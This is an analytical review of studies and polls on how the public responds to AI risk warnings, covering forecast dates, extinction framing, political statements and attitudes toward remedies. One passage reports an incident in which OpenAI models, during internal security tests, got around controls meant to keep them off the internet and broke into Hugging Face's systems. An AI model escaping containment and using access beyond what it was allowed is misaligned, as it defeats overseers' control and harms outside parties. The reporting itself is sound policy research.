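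The occupations described in the 2060 forecast are a more likely reason for people to worry about the next decade than the date itself. All three forecasts described AI replacing software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses, and a teacher who had never imagined AI doing her job could start to worry on reading that, whatever the date. In March 2024, the 2060 forecast put the danger 36 years away, so anyone who took it literally had little new reason to fear for their job before 2034.

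Nearness had more effect in a 2023 study by Choi. People saw more risk in AI when its impacts were near than when they were distant, but not more benefit. Menon and Zhang's result may therefore be specific to forecasts of job loss, or to dates as early as 2026.

The lack of any effect on policy is less surprising. The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) reports that in three earlier experiments by Zhang, making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason. People in its focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A clerk who thinks this way could be alarmed by the 2026 date and sign up for an evening course without changing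 her answers about government policy.

### Why readers may not believe an early date

Menon and Zhang suspect that the 2060 forecast seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, the early date failed for a reason unrelated to identity-protective cognition or solution aversion.

A reader can find the early date less persuasive without distrusting the experts. Suppose she initially sees a 2% chance that AI will be able to replace most workers by 2026 and a 40% chance that it will by 2060. She thinks experts are three times as likely to make either forecast if it is right as if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the 2026 forecast raises her estimate by 4 percentage points, from 2% to 6%, while the 2060 forecast raises hers by 27 points, from 40% to 67%. For the two warnings to add the same amount of worry, losing her job by 2026 would have to trouble her about seven times as much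 as losing it by 2060.

Disbelief of this kind weakens a warning but doesn't make it backfire, since her estimate still rises. But it can polarize an audience whose starting beliefs differ, as in Kahan's climate example. A technology pessimist who starts at 20% for 2026 and trusts the experts just as much ends at 43%, so the gap between the two readers grows from 18 points to 37. Therefore, if an early date moved pessimists much more than optimists in an experiment, that would not be enough to show identity protection.

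UC Merced notes that Menon and Zhang did not test how the credibility of expert forecasts affects people, so their explanation remains a guess. A researcher could test it by giving all readers the same early date, but telling some that it came from forecasters with a good record and others that it came from forecasters with no record. If credibility is the problem, the good record should help among all kinds of readers. Implausibility may also matter less than it seems, since some users of the As-If Machine found its satellite attack hard to believe, but attitudes still changed a lot on average.

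Participants' March 2024 answers are also a poor guide to how people would respond to an equally early date now. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, point out that AI systems have since become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, over a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. Someone who knows that has good reason to take early dates more seriously.

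### What a flat average can hide

The abstract and the university's account give Menon and Zhang's results only as averages for the whole sample, not by party, ideology or attitude to technology. Those averages could hide a split in which the 2026 forecast raised worry by 0.2 standard deviations among technology pessimists and lowered it by the same amount among an equal number of optimists.

If the four groups were equal in size, comparing one date with the control group involves about 1,220 people. That is enough to reliably detect an interaction of about 0.32 standard deviations or larger. A test for technology attitudes would therefore probably detect the split just described, which is 0.4, but would probably miss a split in which one side rose by 0.1 and the other fell by 0.1, a difference of 0.2. Combining all three dates lowers the smallest reliably detectable interaction only a little,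 to about 0.26.

To rule out the possibility that groups moved in opposite directions, researchers need to report the effect in each group, or an interaction with a narrow confidence interval around zero. With 1,220 people, even an estimated interaction of exactly zero would have an interval from about −0.22 to +0.22, so one group could still have risen by 0.11 while the other fell by 0.11.

When results by group are missing, the spread of answers can hint at whether a message pushed two groups apart, because its readers' answers should then be more spread out than the control group's. Suppose two equal groups start 2 points apart on a 7-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each. The standard deviation of the whole sample is then √(1.5² + 1²), or about 1.80. If a message moves each group 0.3 points further out, the overall standard deviation rises to √(1.5² + 1.3²), or about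 1.98. An experiment with 610 people in each condition would detect that difference about two times in three.

The hint is almost useless if the groups start with the same average view, as Republicans and Democrats roughly did on AI around that time. The same movement would then raise the standard deviation only from 1.50 to 1.53. Comparing spreads might therefore reveal a split between technology optimists and pessimists, who presumably start far apart, but would be very unlikely to reveal a new split between the parties.

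In a talk at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but individual reactions differed.

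| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject. Although estimates rose by 6 points overall, no expert raised theirs. But the fall among experts comes from two people, who each lowered their estimate by about 20 points, and Kestin and Soares describe the evidence for it as weak (p = .25).

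The steady trend from newcomers to experts has better statistical support, but it may result from when the question was asked. Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had heard about the subject beforehand. Someone shaken by the talk might decide in retrospect that she had known only "a little", while someone unmoved might feel that he had heard it all before. The trend would then reflect the talk's effect on people's answers, rather than an effect of prior knowledge on persuasion.

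The survey also had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The results illustrate hidden subgroups well, but they can't show how a Republican or a technology optimist in the general public would react.

### Extinction in the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran much larger experiments, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation.

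Participants in three groups read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about AI's immediate harms and one about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in slant or style.

The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed people's answers, compared with seeing no headlines. Blank cells are comparisons that the article does not report.

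| Judgment about AI | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| Capable of causing existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| Capable of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Capable of causing immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

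Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so they adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. After this adjustment, only the effects of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 were clearly significant. The only result that suggested distraction, the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Reading about extinction made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause it, and there is little sign that they took present harms less seriously.

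This doesn't isolate the effect of nearness, because extinction and biased software differ in many ways besides timing. But it weakens the idea that warnings of extinction generally put people off.

The samples were balanced for ideology, so they are well suited to testing whether liberals and conservatives reacted differently, but the article reports only averages. In Study 3, the estimate of 0.12 on the five-point scale had a p-value of .02, which implies a standard error of about 0.05. If the sample were split into liberal and conservative halves, the difference between their reactions would have a standard error about twice as large. If the estimate for the question about existential harm was similarly precise, Study 3 could reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 points between the two groups' reactions.

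That is more than the whole average effect, so the study could easily miss conservatives reacting half as strongly as liberals. A test for a backfire, however, would be very unlikely to miss one. For conservatives to become less convinced while the average rose by 0.25, liberals would have to rise by more than 0.50, and the two sides' reactions would differ by more than half a point. Hoes and Gilardi have archived their data and code publicly, so other researchers should be able to run this test.

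### A longer list of dangers

The larger a warning's average effect, the less likely it is that the average hides a backfire among some readers. In another experiment, from May 2024, some Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on the dangers of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read about its benefits, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The article about dangers made people's expectations of AI's effects more negative by 0.80 points on a 7-point scale. For half the readers to have become more positive, the other half would need to have become more negative by an average of over 1.6 points, which would be a large effect for one page of text.

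The article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation of AI by 0.21 points, whereas Menon and Zhang's forecasts did not change policy preferences. This may be because the studies asked different questions. People can say that regulation is important without accepting any particular policy, but supporting a universal basic income means accepting a specific and expensive programme. The article was also longer and gave people several reasons to want rules, while the job forecasts gave them one.

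The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The control group had no article to skip, and it ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 877 in the group that read about the dangers. This rule would have excluded people who clicked past the warning because it irritated them, and a backfire might be expected in people like that. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people who read a warning properly, but weaker evidence about everyone who might come across it.

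With about 2,200 people in the two groups, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in effect of roughly 0.24 standard deviations between two equal halves of the sample. The published results are again averages, and the researchers left differences between kinds of people to future work.

Experiments from 2026 have not yet filled this gap. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) compared articles about AI's risks and its progress in Germany, but it examined how people evaluate AI as a source of scientific information rather than how much they fear it.

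### Choosing between messages

Trippenbach and colleagues come closest to a comparison between voters. They want the public to press for AI regulation and set out to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

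Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they saw each message three or four times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving every message a high score.

Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last, and it was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

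Their method can't support that conclusion, because it only compares messages with each other. If a message about jobs made 6 more people in 100 sign a petition, one about children 5 more and one about extinction 3 more, the extinction message would rank last even though it worked. It would also rank last if the changes were +1, 0 and −4, but then it would have backfired. The test had no control group, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Hoes and Gilardi used a control group and found that headlines about extinction made people more concerned about it.

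The ranking is also weaker evidence about nearness than it seems. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction did poorly because extinction is abstract and far from everyday life, and because people avoid reminders of death. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI. Weapons of mass destruction are also remote from most people's lives and involve death, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. A fairer test would give some readers an early date and others a late date for the same catastrophe.

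Each theme had only three sentences, so a single sentence could greatly affect a theme's result. One message about mental health, in the voice of someone whom an AI therapist had left doubting what was real, did badly enough to lower the result for its whole theme. Without it, people chose the mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Three different sentences about extinction might also have done better, though probably not better than the ones about jobs.

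Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, the only political difference that Trippenbach and colleagues highlight. They attribute this to a worldview concerned with security. Age could explain part of the difference, since older Americans are more likely to have voted for Trump. Solution aversion is another possible explanation, because keeping weapons away from enemies is a job for the armed forces and the police, whom many conservatives trust more than they trust regulators.

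## Optimistic and pessimistic political statements about AI

Most experiments with AI warnings have reported only averages, but Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) compared technology optimists with pessimists in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in the weeks before the 2024 American presidential election and found that political statements about AI mostly weakened the opinions people already had.

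### Three statements and three petitions

Participants first wrote a few lines about how automation and AI were affecting jobs. From these answers, a language model classed 37% of people as pessimistic, 23% as balanced and 11% as optimistic. The other 29% didn't know or gave no clear answer.

Three groups then each read a short statement by an invented politician, while a control group read nothing. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the gains going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. The forecast and the promise always changed together, so readers may have been reacting to either.

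Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, wrote two arguments for or against intervention, and chose as many as they liked of nine policies, such as a robot tax or higher unemployment benefits. Finally, they could agree to sign one of three petitions on Change.org, each matching one of the statements.

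### More demand for action, but no more signatures

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table gives differences from the control group in percentage points.

| Outcome | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
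| Would sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | −1.3 | −3.4 | −0.9 |
| Would sign the balanced petition | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Would sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4 | +0.9 |

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany. Italians probably reacted more strongly than Germans, since the 95% interval for the gap between the two countries runs from about 2 to 14 points, although Battiston and colleagues say they found no significant differences between countries.

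All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulating technology companies, redistributing income and improving education. The optimistic statement's effect on redistribution is odd, because someone who has just become more hopeful about jobs has less reason to want it. Uneven dropout may explain the result. *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (2024), the experiment's registry entry, lists four planned groups of 2,900 people. The control group ended up with 3,304, while the other groups averaged about 2,700, or 18% fewer. People who finished reading a statement and answering its questions may have been more diligent than the control group, and so ticked more boxes.

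Battiston and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on traits such as age, education and income, and the results held. But this can't correct for differences in patience. They also report that the effects roughly doubled when they excluded people who had made three or more mistakes on the questions, and suggest that the main results may understate the effects. The control group had no questions to answer, so this removed careless people only from the groups that read a statement. Some of the increase could come from comparing careful readers with a control group that still included careless people.

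The pessimistic statement made more people want politicians to act, but its effect on willingness to sign a petition was small and uncertain, with an interval from about −1.7 to +3.3 points. The optimistic statement mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, possibly because readers concluded that workers needed less protection. The balanced statement mainly reduced support for the optimistic petition. Both of these statements reduced willingness to sign by 5.1 points in the United States, and by smaller, non-significant amounts in Germany and Italy.

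*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* reports that, in a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, those who believed AI replaces workers tended to be less politically engaged. In the petition experiment, however, the pessimistic statement was the only one that did not reduce willingness to sign. Survey respondents may have held their beliefs for years, and reading one speech about job losses is unlikely to have the same effect as expecting them for years.

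Agreeing to sign a petition also doesn't mean that someone will sign it. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign one on the website, and the researchers couldn't trace which statement each of them had read. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

### Optimists and pessimists move closer together

If people were engaging in motivated reasoning, a technology optimist should dismiss the pessimistic politician, while a pessimist should feel vindicated and want intervention even more. In their *Analysis Plan for “Beliefs and Attitudes on Automation and AI”*, Battiston and colleagues had predicted that statements would have more influence on people who already leaned the same way, and so would increase polarization.

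They found the opposite. The optimistic statement reduced both demand for intervention and mentions of job losses, but only among people who started out pessimistic. The pessimistic statement increased mentions of job losses mostly among people who started out optimistic.

The averages give a rough idea of the size of these effects. If the whole 2.6-point fall in demand for intervention came from pessimists, who were 37% of the sample, their own demand fell by about 7 points. But optimists were only 11% of the sample, so they can't account for most of the 12.1-point rise in mentions of job losses. Even half of it would have required a 54-point rise among optimists. Battiston and colleagues presumably mean that the average optimist reacted more strongly than the average pessimist. If mentions rose by 30 points among optimists, for example, they must have risen by about 10 among everyone else.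 Both groups would then have moved in the same direction, as in parallel updating, but the less worried group would have moved further, narrowing the gap.

Optimists' stronger reaction showed in the arguments they gave. Battiston and colleagues don't claim that optimists also reacted more strongly in their demand for intervention, so the pessimistic statement may not have brought the two sides closer on whether politicians should act.

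It doesn't seem to have brought them closer on petitions either. The researchers measured polarization by multiplying the share of signers who chose the optimistic petition by the share who chose the pessimistic one. This index fell by 0.095 after the balanced statement and by 0.037 after the optimistic one, but rose by 0.013 after the pessimistic one. The index is a strange measure of agreement, since it would fall to zero if every optimist stopped signing, however many people signed the pessimistic petition.

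The pessimistic statement may also have divided people by how they feel about technology in their daily lives. It raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 4.5 points among those with negative feelings, while the change among everyone else works out at about zero. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p is roughly .08). People reported these feelings at the end of the survey, so the statement may have affected who counted as negative.

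An older experiment found that people's views of a danger can converge while their views of policy do not. For *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed 5,147 workers and jobseekers in the United States and Germany in 2019, and told some of them about research finding that robots had caused no overall loss of jobs. This reduced worry about rising unemployment among pessimists and people with neutral views, but not among optimists, who were less worried to begin with. However, the optimists then wanted less government intervention, while pessimists didn't change their policy views and neutral people wanted slightly more intervention.

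Arntz and colleagues suggest that the neutral group may have come to see the problem as small enough for governments to manage. Frightening forecasts may sometimes fail to raise support for policy because they make the problem seem too big to manage. But Arntz and colleagues used a reassuring message, and a warning might not simply have the opposite effect.

### Simpler explanations for the convergence

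Pessimists may have had less room to react to the pessimistic statement. As an invented example, suppose 60% of pessimists and 15% of optimists would mention job losses without reading anything, and the statement persuades a fifth of the remaining people in each group. Mentions then rise by 8 percentage points among pessimists and 17 among optimists, although both groups were equally easy to persuade. If optimists were more resistant and the statement persuaded only 12% of those remaining, their mentions would still rise by 10 points. A larger rise among optimists therefore doesn't rule out some motivated resistance, but it makes strong resistance unlikely and is hard to reconcile with backfire.

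Some readers may also have repeated what they had just read. To get past the questions about the pessimistic statement, they had to select an answer saying that AI and automation reduce employment opportunities, and on the next screen they had to write two arguments about intervention. Pessimists might have mentioned jobs anyway, but the statement gave optimists an argument they might not have thought of otherwise. The language model had also been told to class people as optimists if they praised AI without mentioning jobs, so the subject was new to some of them.

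The effects probably faded quickly, as they should have if people were only repeating the statement. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention (p = .80). With that many participants, they would very probably have detected the original effects if these had lasted in full, but could easily have missed effects half as large. Even if the effects faded, some participants may have been persuaded at first, since people also forget arguments they once found convincing.

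Weak opinions are another possible explanation. Only 24% of the control group knew that chatbots work by prediction, and the language model classified 40% of the optimists as highly certain of their views, compared with 54% of the pessimists. In the tests of the As-If Machine, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that familiarity with the topic was the only trait that reliably weakened the effect on how close the danger felt. The writing exercise mainly reduced the number of people who thought the issue had almost nothing to do with them.

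This can explain why the optimists changed their views, but not why the optimistic statement affected the pessimists, who were the most certain group, or why it failed to reduce demand for intervention among people who had no clear view beforehand. Those people did account for most of the fall in willingness to sign a petition, so weak opinions may matter more for political action than for policy views. A better explanation for the pessimists' response is that they had rarely heard a politician argue that AI would create jobs, and learned more from that argument than from another prediction of job losses.

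Dropout could also have biased this result. If optimists who disliked the pessimistic statement quit the survey, the remaining optimists would seem unusually open-minded. Battiston and colleagues recorded everyone's opinion before showing the statements, so they could check whether optimists dropped out more often after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

### Politicians without a party

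The invented politicians belonged to no party, which made it easier for readers to accept an unwelcome argument. Some readers could have guessed a party from the promises to protect workers or promote innovation. But when the researchers asked whether the survey was politically biased, 84% said no, and the rest split evenly between seeing a left-wing bias and a right-wing one.

Political ideology made no significant difference to people's reactions. The survey also included Kahan's questions about worldview. The pessimistic statement changed willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by almost the same amount among individualists (+1.8 points) and egalitarians (+1.9), although neither change was significant. This is only a rough test of Kahan's theory, because the two groups overlap and each is defined by only one of his two scales. People can also be optimistic about technology without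 belonging to a group of optimists, so changing their minds about it may do little to harm their standing with others.

A party label could easily change the results. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which Americans discussed a common economic misconception with a chatbot and were less persuaded if they had first heard that it was biased against their side. A politician's party would presumably be at least as hard to ignore as that warning.

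The experiment also took place before the parties clearly differed over AI and jobs. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found no reliable gap between the parties through 2025 in how likely people thought AI was to displace workers, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points by early 2026. Repeating the experiment now, with some politicians labelled as Democrats and others as Republicans, would test whether optimists still listen to pessimists from the other party.

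### Job losses with no date

None of the statements gave a date, so the results don't show whether an early date would have divided optimists and pessimists. The statements also didn't make the danger feel more personal. Participants' estimates of their own chance of losing their job to AI or automation within five years did not differ significantly between the groups, and if anything, people who read a statement were slightly less worried. An optimist might accept that AI will eventually take other people's jobs but resist the idea that it will take hers next year.

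All three politicians talked about work, and none mentioned a catastrophe. Job losses are a familiar problem, and people can accept that they will happen while still believing that AI is useful. It is harder to stay optimistic about AI while accepting that it might cause human extinction. The remedies the politicians promised were also mild. A technology optimist can support protection for displaced clerks and still want companies to build better AI as fast as they can, but she can't support a ban on building AI and still want that.

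## What happens when an AI warning comes with a remedy

Battiston and colleagues paired each politician's forecast with a promised policy, so their experiment can't test solution aversion. If solution aversion applies to AI, conservatives should doubt the danger most when the warning comes with a call for government regulation, and technology enthusiasts when it comes with a call for a slowdown. Testing this would take an experiment like Campbell and Kay's, which pairs the same warning with different remedies. Nobody appears to have published one on AI.

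### Experiments that came close

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries that varied the features of AI regulation. The experiment shows which rules people prefer, but not whether an unpopular rule makes them doubt the danger. In the same survey, people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. This correlation could mean that worry made people want rules, or that people who dislike rules played down the risk. Political ideology made no difference to support for regulation. If conservatives dislike AI rules no more than other people do, solution aversion gives them no extra reason to doubt the danger.

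In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Three groups each read an article explaining that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, and a control group read no article. One article covered only the risks, one was more hopeful and highlighted efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

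The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk of an existential catastrophe as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator by similar amounts. The hopeful article was both less alarming about the danger and more encouraging about solutions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a remedy. It also didn't compare different kinds of remedy.

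A trial registered for August to November 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, varies which identity participants have in mind when they think about AI's consequences. Participants then divide $100 among four organisations and rate several policies. The results could provide evidence about identity protection, but this trial doesn't vary the remedy either.

### Two rounds of focus groups

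*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, provides the most direct evidence on how American conservatives and liberals react to AI warnings that come with remedies. It summarises two rounds of focus groups, held in late July and mid-August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

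The message started with problems people already knew about, such as job losses, data centres and harm to children. It then turned to catastrophic risks, and ended with six safeguards. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks. AI companies would have to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" to turn off their AI in a crisis. The government would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

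In the first round, participants supported the safeguards whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Solution aversion does not easily explain the doubt of those who supported the safeguards, since people who like a remedy have no reason to deny the problem to avoid it. The safeguards came last, so the conservatives who doubted the catastrophe may have been expecting a worse remedy. Engagious found that conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" as a concept, because they distrusted bureaucracy. But their doubt about the catastrophe may also have been unrelated to remedies.

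The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, even though Republicans gave OpenAI, Altman's company, a much better reputation score than Democrats did in the poll The Washington Times reported in May. John Gerzema, who heads the firm behind the poll, linked AI companies' rise among Republicans to their innovation and market dominance. Someone can admire a company for those things and still think its chief executive exaggerates.

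For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a real incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during internal security tests in July, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer saw the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

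Conservatives could have responded this way without any motivated reasoning. Suppose, using invented figures, that a conservative and a liberal both see a 10% chance that AI will escape human control and do great harm. The conservative thinks executives would talk up their products' power anyway, so she judges their warnings only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The liberal judges the warnings three times as likely if the danger is real. By Bayes' rule, the warnings raise her estimate to 12% and his to 25%, a gap of 13 points. If both judge the incident to be five times as likely when the danger is real, it would raise both estimates from 10% to 36%, leaving no gap.

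The incident also made the danger seem nearer, because something like it had already happened. The second script did better with conservatives than the first, though it should have done worse if near warnings generally put them off. But the story also gave people proof of the danger, and that alone may explain the result.

### How much the focus groups can show

Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear about the executives or the incident, and it also changed other parts of the script between rounds. The second version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Either change could have made listeners more receptive before they heard about Hugging Face.

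Chance is another possible explanation, and Engagious gives no group sizes or dial scores that would help rule it out. Suppose 10 conservative men took part in each round, and 4 found catastrophe plausible in the first and 8 in the second. Even if conservative men's views hadn't changed, a difference that large would occur about one time in six. If 8 out of 10 approve of a kill switch, the share of all conservative men who approve could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

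Another aim stated in the summary is to identify a "compelling narrative" for safety rules, but a message that a firm has rewritten until it works needs to be tested on new people. Engagious also tried an opposing script of optimistic claims about health, food and the economy, and participants found many of them hard to believe. The AI industry might have written a more convincing script. Every participant received a message, so there was no comparison group that could help rule out backfire.

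Focus groups reveal how people reason better than polls do, and they can bring out objections that a pollster might not have thought to offer as answers. In these groups, some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservatives did accept government safeguards after hearing an alarming story about AI, though grudgingly, according to Engagious.

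### What each party wants done about AI

Solution aversion predicts a split between the parties only if they dislike different remedies, and their positions on AI rules have varied. In surveys of about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and 2023, Republicans were less supportive of AI regulation than Democrats. But among ordinary voters, Republicans were at one point more supportive of the most drastic remedy, a ban on AI. In an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats in the control group supported a ban.

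*Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that tracks opinion with automated surveys, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The project suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful new technology when their own party is in charge. If so, whether Republicans or Democrats dislike a slowdown as a remedy could depend on which party holds the presidency.

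*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict government regulation of AI in April 2025. It also reports that party made no significant difference after adjustment for other traits, including ideology. But ideology overlaps so much with party that adjusting for it could remove most of a real partisan gap.

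More recent polls ask about particular policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters.

| Proposal | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 88% | 83% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 84% | 83% |
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% |
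| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |
| Standards led by government rather than companies | 67% | 61% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | 65% | 71% |
| National-security testing by the government | 56% | 65% |
| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% |

Republicans were more supportive of the measures that sound like defence, and Democrats were slightly more supportive of government-led standards. But most of these gaps could be due to chance. The survey included about 339 Republicans, and if it had as many Democrats, each gap has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Only the 11-point gap on export controls exceeds that, and because it was the largest of many gaps, it could also be due to chance.

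Support also depends on the alternative. In the same poll, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% chose it over mandatory standards. Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, and 38% when it was data centres with them. A voter who hears a warning and a proposed ban may therefore dislike the ban much less if he thinks the alternative is to do nothing.

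Other polls broadly agree that AI rules have support in both parties. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that majorities of both parties favoured five proposals before Congress, even though many people were receptive to the argument that regulation harms innovation. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July poll that found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency. The difference between the parties is clearer when a poll presents regulation as a trade-off. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) asked voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead over China. Most chose the rules, but Republicans were more opposed to regulation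 than Democrats or independents.

Politicians could still make a remedy partisan. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of legislators during the early years of AI policy, lists the choice of policy tool among the things that can divide the parties. It found broad support for AI policy in both parties, partly because neither had yet signalled which position was its own.

That has not happened to the kill switch so far. On 23 July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The bill's sponsors evidently wanted the remedy before they found a vivid example. Through solution attraction, voters who already favour a kill switch may likewise find the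 incident especially alarming.

### Disliking a remedy without denying the danger

Someone who opposes a rule on AI may be just as worried as someone who supports it. The conservative men who worried that nothing would restrain China objected to national rules because they didn't expect those rules to work. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, which people who think AI is harmless would be unlikely to do.

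Most polls can't show whether disliking a remedy makes people doubt the danger. In the survey by Eichen and colleagues, 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity and 54% wanted strict regulation. These could be almost entirely the same people, or as few as 7% of Republicans could hold both views, with another 46% seeing a threat to humanity but not wanting strict regulation.

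Some survey questions combine a belief and a remedy so that the answers can't separate them. The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. A libertarian who is terrified of AI but wants Congress to stay out of it has no good answer, because disagreeing would make him look like someone who denies the risk.

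Technology enthusiasts don't necessarily dislike rules either. In a survey of 3,524 US adults, *What governs attitudes towards AI* found that the benefit people expected from AI was related to their attitudes toward its use, but not toward its governance. Enthusiasts may be less willing to accept a slowdown. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which used data from 2023, found that people who trusted AI and the companies that make it were less inclined to support slowing its development or banning some advanced kinds. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no such link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation in general. The surveys differ too much to support a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a slowdown would be a better test of solution aversion among enthusiasts than a safety rule. Even then, an enthusiast's opposition to a slowdown may be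 the result of thinking the risk is small rather than the cause.

### An experiment with two factors

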